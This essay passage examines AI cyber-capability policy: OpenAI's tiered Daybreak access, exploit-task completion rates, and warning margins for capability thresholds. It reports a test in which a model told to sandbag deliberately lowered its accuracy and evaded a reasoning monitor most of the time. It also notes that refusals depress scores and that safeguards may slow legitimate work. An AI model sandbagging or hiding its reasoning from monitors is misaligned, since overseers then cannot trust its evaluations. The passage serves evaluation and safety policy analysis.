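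The reply therefore shows that withholding code review from everyone would be a mistake, but not that large-scale discovery is safe regardless of who does it. OpenAI's practice partly reflects this. Although finding vulnerabilities does not by itself make a model Critical, OpenAI blocks agents from searching for them on a large scale unless the user belongs to its trusted access programme.

### Access for vetted users

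Tiered access is meant to give defenders capabilities that are withheld from the public. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When the tiers began in August, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for validating exploits and doing more advanced research.

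OpenAI's system card reports how much of different kinds of work each model completes with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Kind of work | Sol, ordinary | Sol, Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | Not stated | 100% | Not stated | 100% |
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing defences by simulating an attacker | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

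Blue makes the largest difference to proof-of-concept exploits, which help defenders separate real flaws from false alarms and decide which to repair first. In a separate evaluation of more advanced requests, such as combining exploits into a longer attack, Astra completed only 3.5% even with Blue. Axios reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%.

The tiers thus let vetted defenders show that a flaw is real, and reserve most help with complete attacks for a smaller group. This fits the argument that danger increases with each step towards an attack. The tiers address the objection about skilled people less well, because an expert who gets hold of a Blue account could obtain a proof of concept and develop the rest of the attack herself.

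OpenAI recognises that intruders may take over trusted accounts and that legitimate members may go beyond their approved work. It requires individual Blue members to turn on extra account security and continues to monitor them after they join. The NCSC found that attackers used illegally resold access to commercial models, which suggests that these measures matter.

Vetting also disadvantages defenders who aren't given access. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a large company can probably prove its identity and purpose more easily than they can. For Astra, OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Blue later. In the meantime, most defenders had a model that completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits.

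The tiers also don't restrict people who use other models. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it later estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2. If the lag stays that short, tiered access mainly gives defenders time. Its value depends on how many systems they can repair before similar abilities become available without restrictions.

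### Two ways to misread a score

A low exploitation score does not prove that a model is safe, because the agent may have had too small a budget, used a poor scaffold or refused the task. Refusals can lower a score considerably. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% as graded, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure because an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

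A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect a model that secretly chose to sandbag. Astra's high cyber scores give no sign of sandbagging, but a low score from a future model of this kind would be less reassuring.

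A high code-reading score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may still raise many false alarms on ordinary software or be unable to turn its findings into exploits. If a company heavily restricts such a model, it takes help away from defenders and may barely hinder attackers.

A simple calculation shows how little each result may prove. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has reached a threshold. Of models that have reached it, 30% would still score low on the company's exploitation test, because the test doesn't bring out their full ability. Of models that have not, 95% would score low. After a low score, the chance that the model has reached the threshold is

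(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.4%.

The risk has fallen by about two thirds, to 3.4%, which may still be too high if the possible harm is severe. Now suppose that 99% of models above the threshold and 80% of those below it would score high on a code-reading test. A high score would raise the chance that a model is above the threshold only from 10% to about 12%. These percentages are invented and the real ones are unknown, but a test provides little evidence whenever models on both sides of the threshold get similar scores.

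This is also why METR's list of common elements includes full elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out everything a model can do. Better elicitation would reduce the 30% in the example and make a low score more informative.

### Leaving a margin

Even an accurate test describes only the model that took it. By the time a company has built and checked new protections, it may have a stronger model. It therefore needs to act at a score below the one it considers dangerous:

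warning level = dangerous level − (monthly growth × months needed) − likely underestimate.

The best published ExploitGym score rose from 17.5% in May 2026 to 42.4% in September, or roughly six percentage points a month, ignoring the differences between the two tests. Suppose a company considered a score of 40% dangerous, tested its models every two months and needed another month to strengthen its protections. At that rate, the score could rise by 18 points in those three months, so the company would need to act at 22%. If the test also understated ability by five points, the company would need to act at 17%, a score Mythos Preview had already passed in May.

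OpenAI strengthened its controls on August 7, before it was sure that Astra was Critical. But Astra already existed, and the company had to pause work on it while putting those controls in place. Only about six months had passed since OpenAI deployed its first High model. An earlier warning, based on the trend across models, would have given OpenAI time to prepare before training Astra.

The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence that the margin was too small. The framework makes safeguards during development a general requirement at Critical, but no model involved in the incident had that rating. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. Tests of dangerous capabilities can therefore require strong protections before a model reaches Critical.

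A larger margin applies strict measures to some models that don't need them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. The right margin therefore depends on the measure. Isolating a model during tests inconveniences few people outside the company, so it makes sense to start early. Refusing security requests from the public affects every defender who lacks special access, so there is more reason to wait for evidence that the model can exploit the vulnerabilities it finds.
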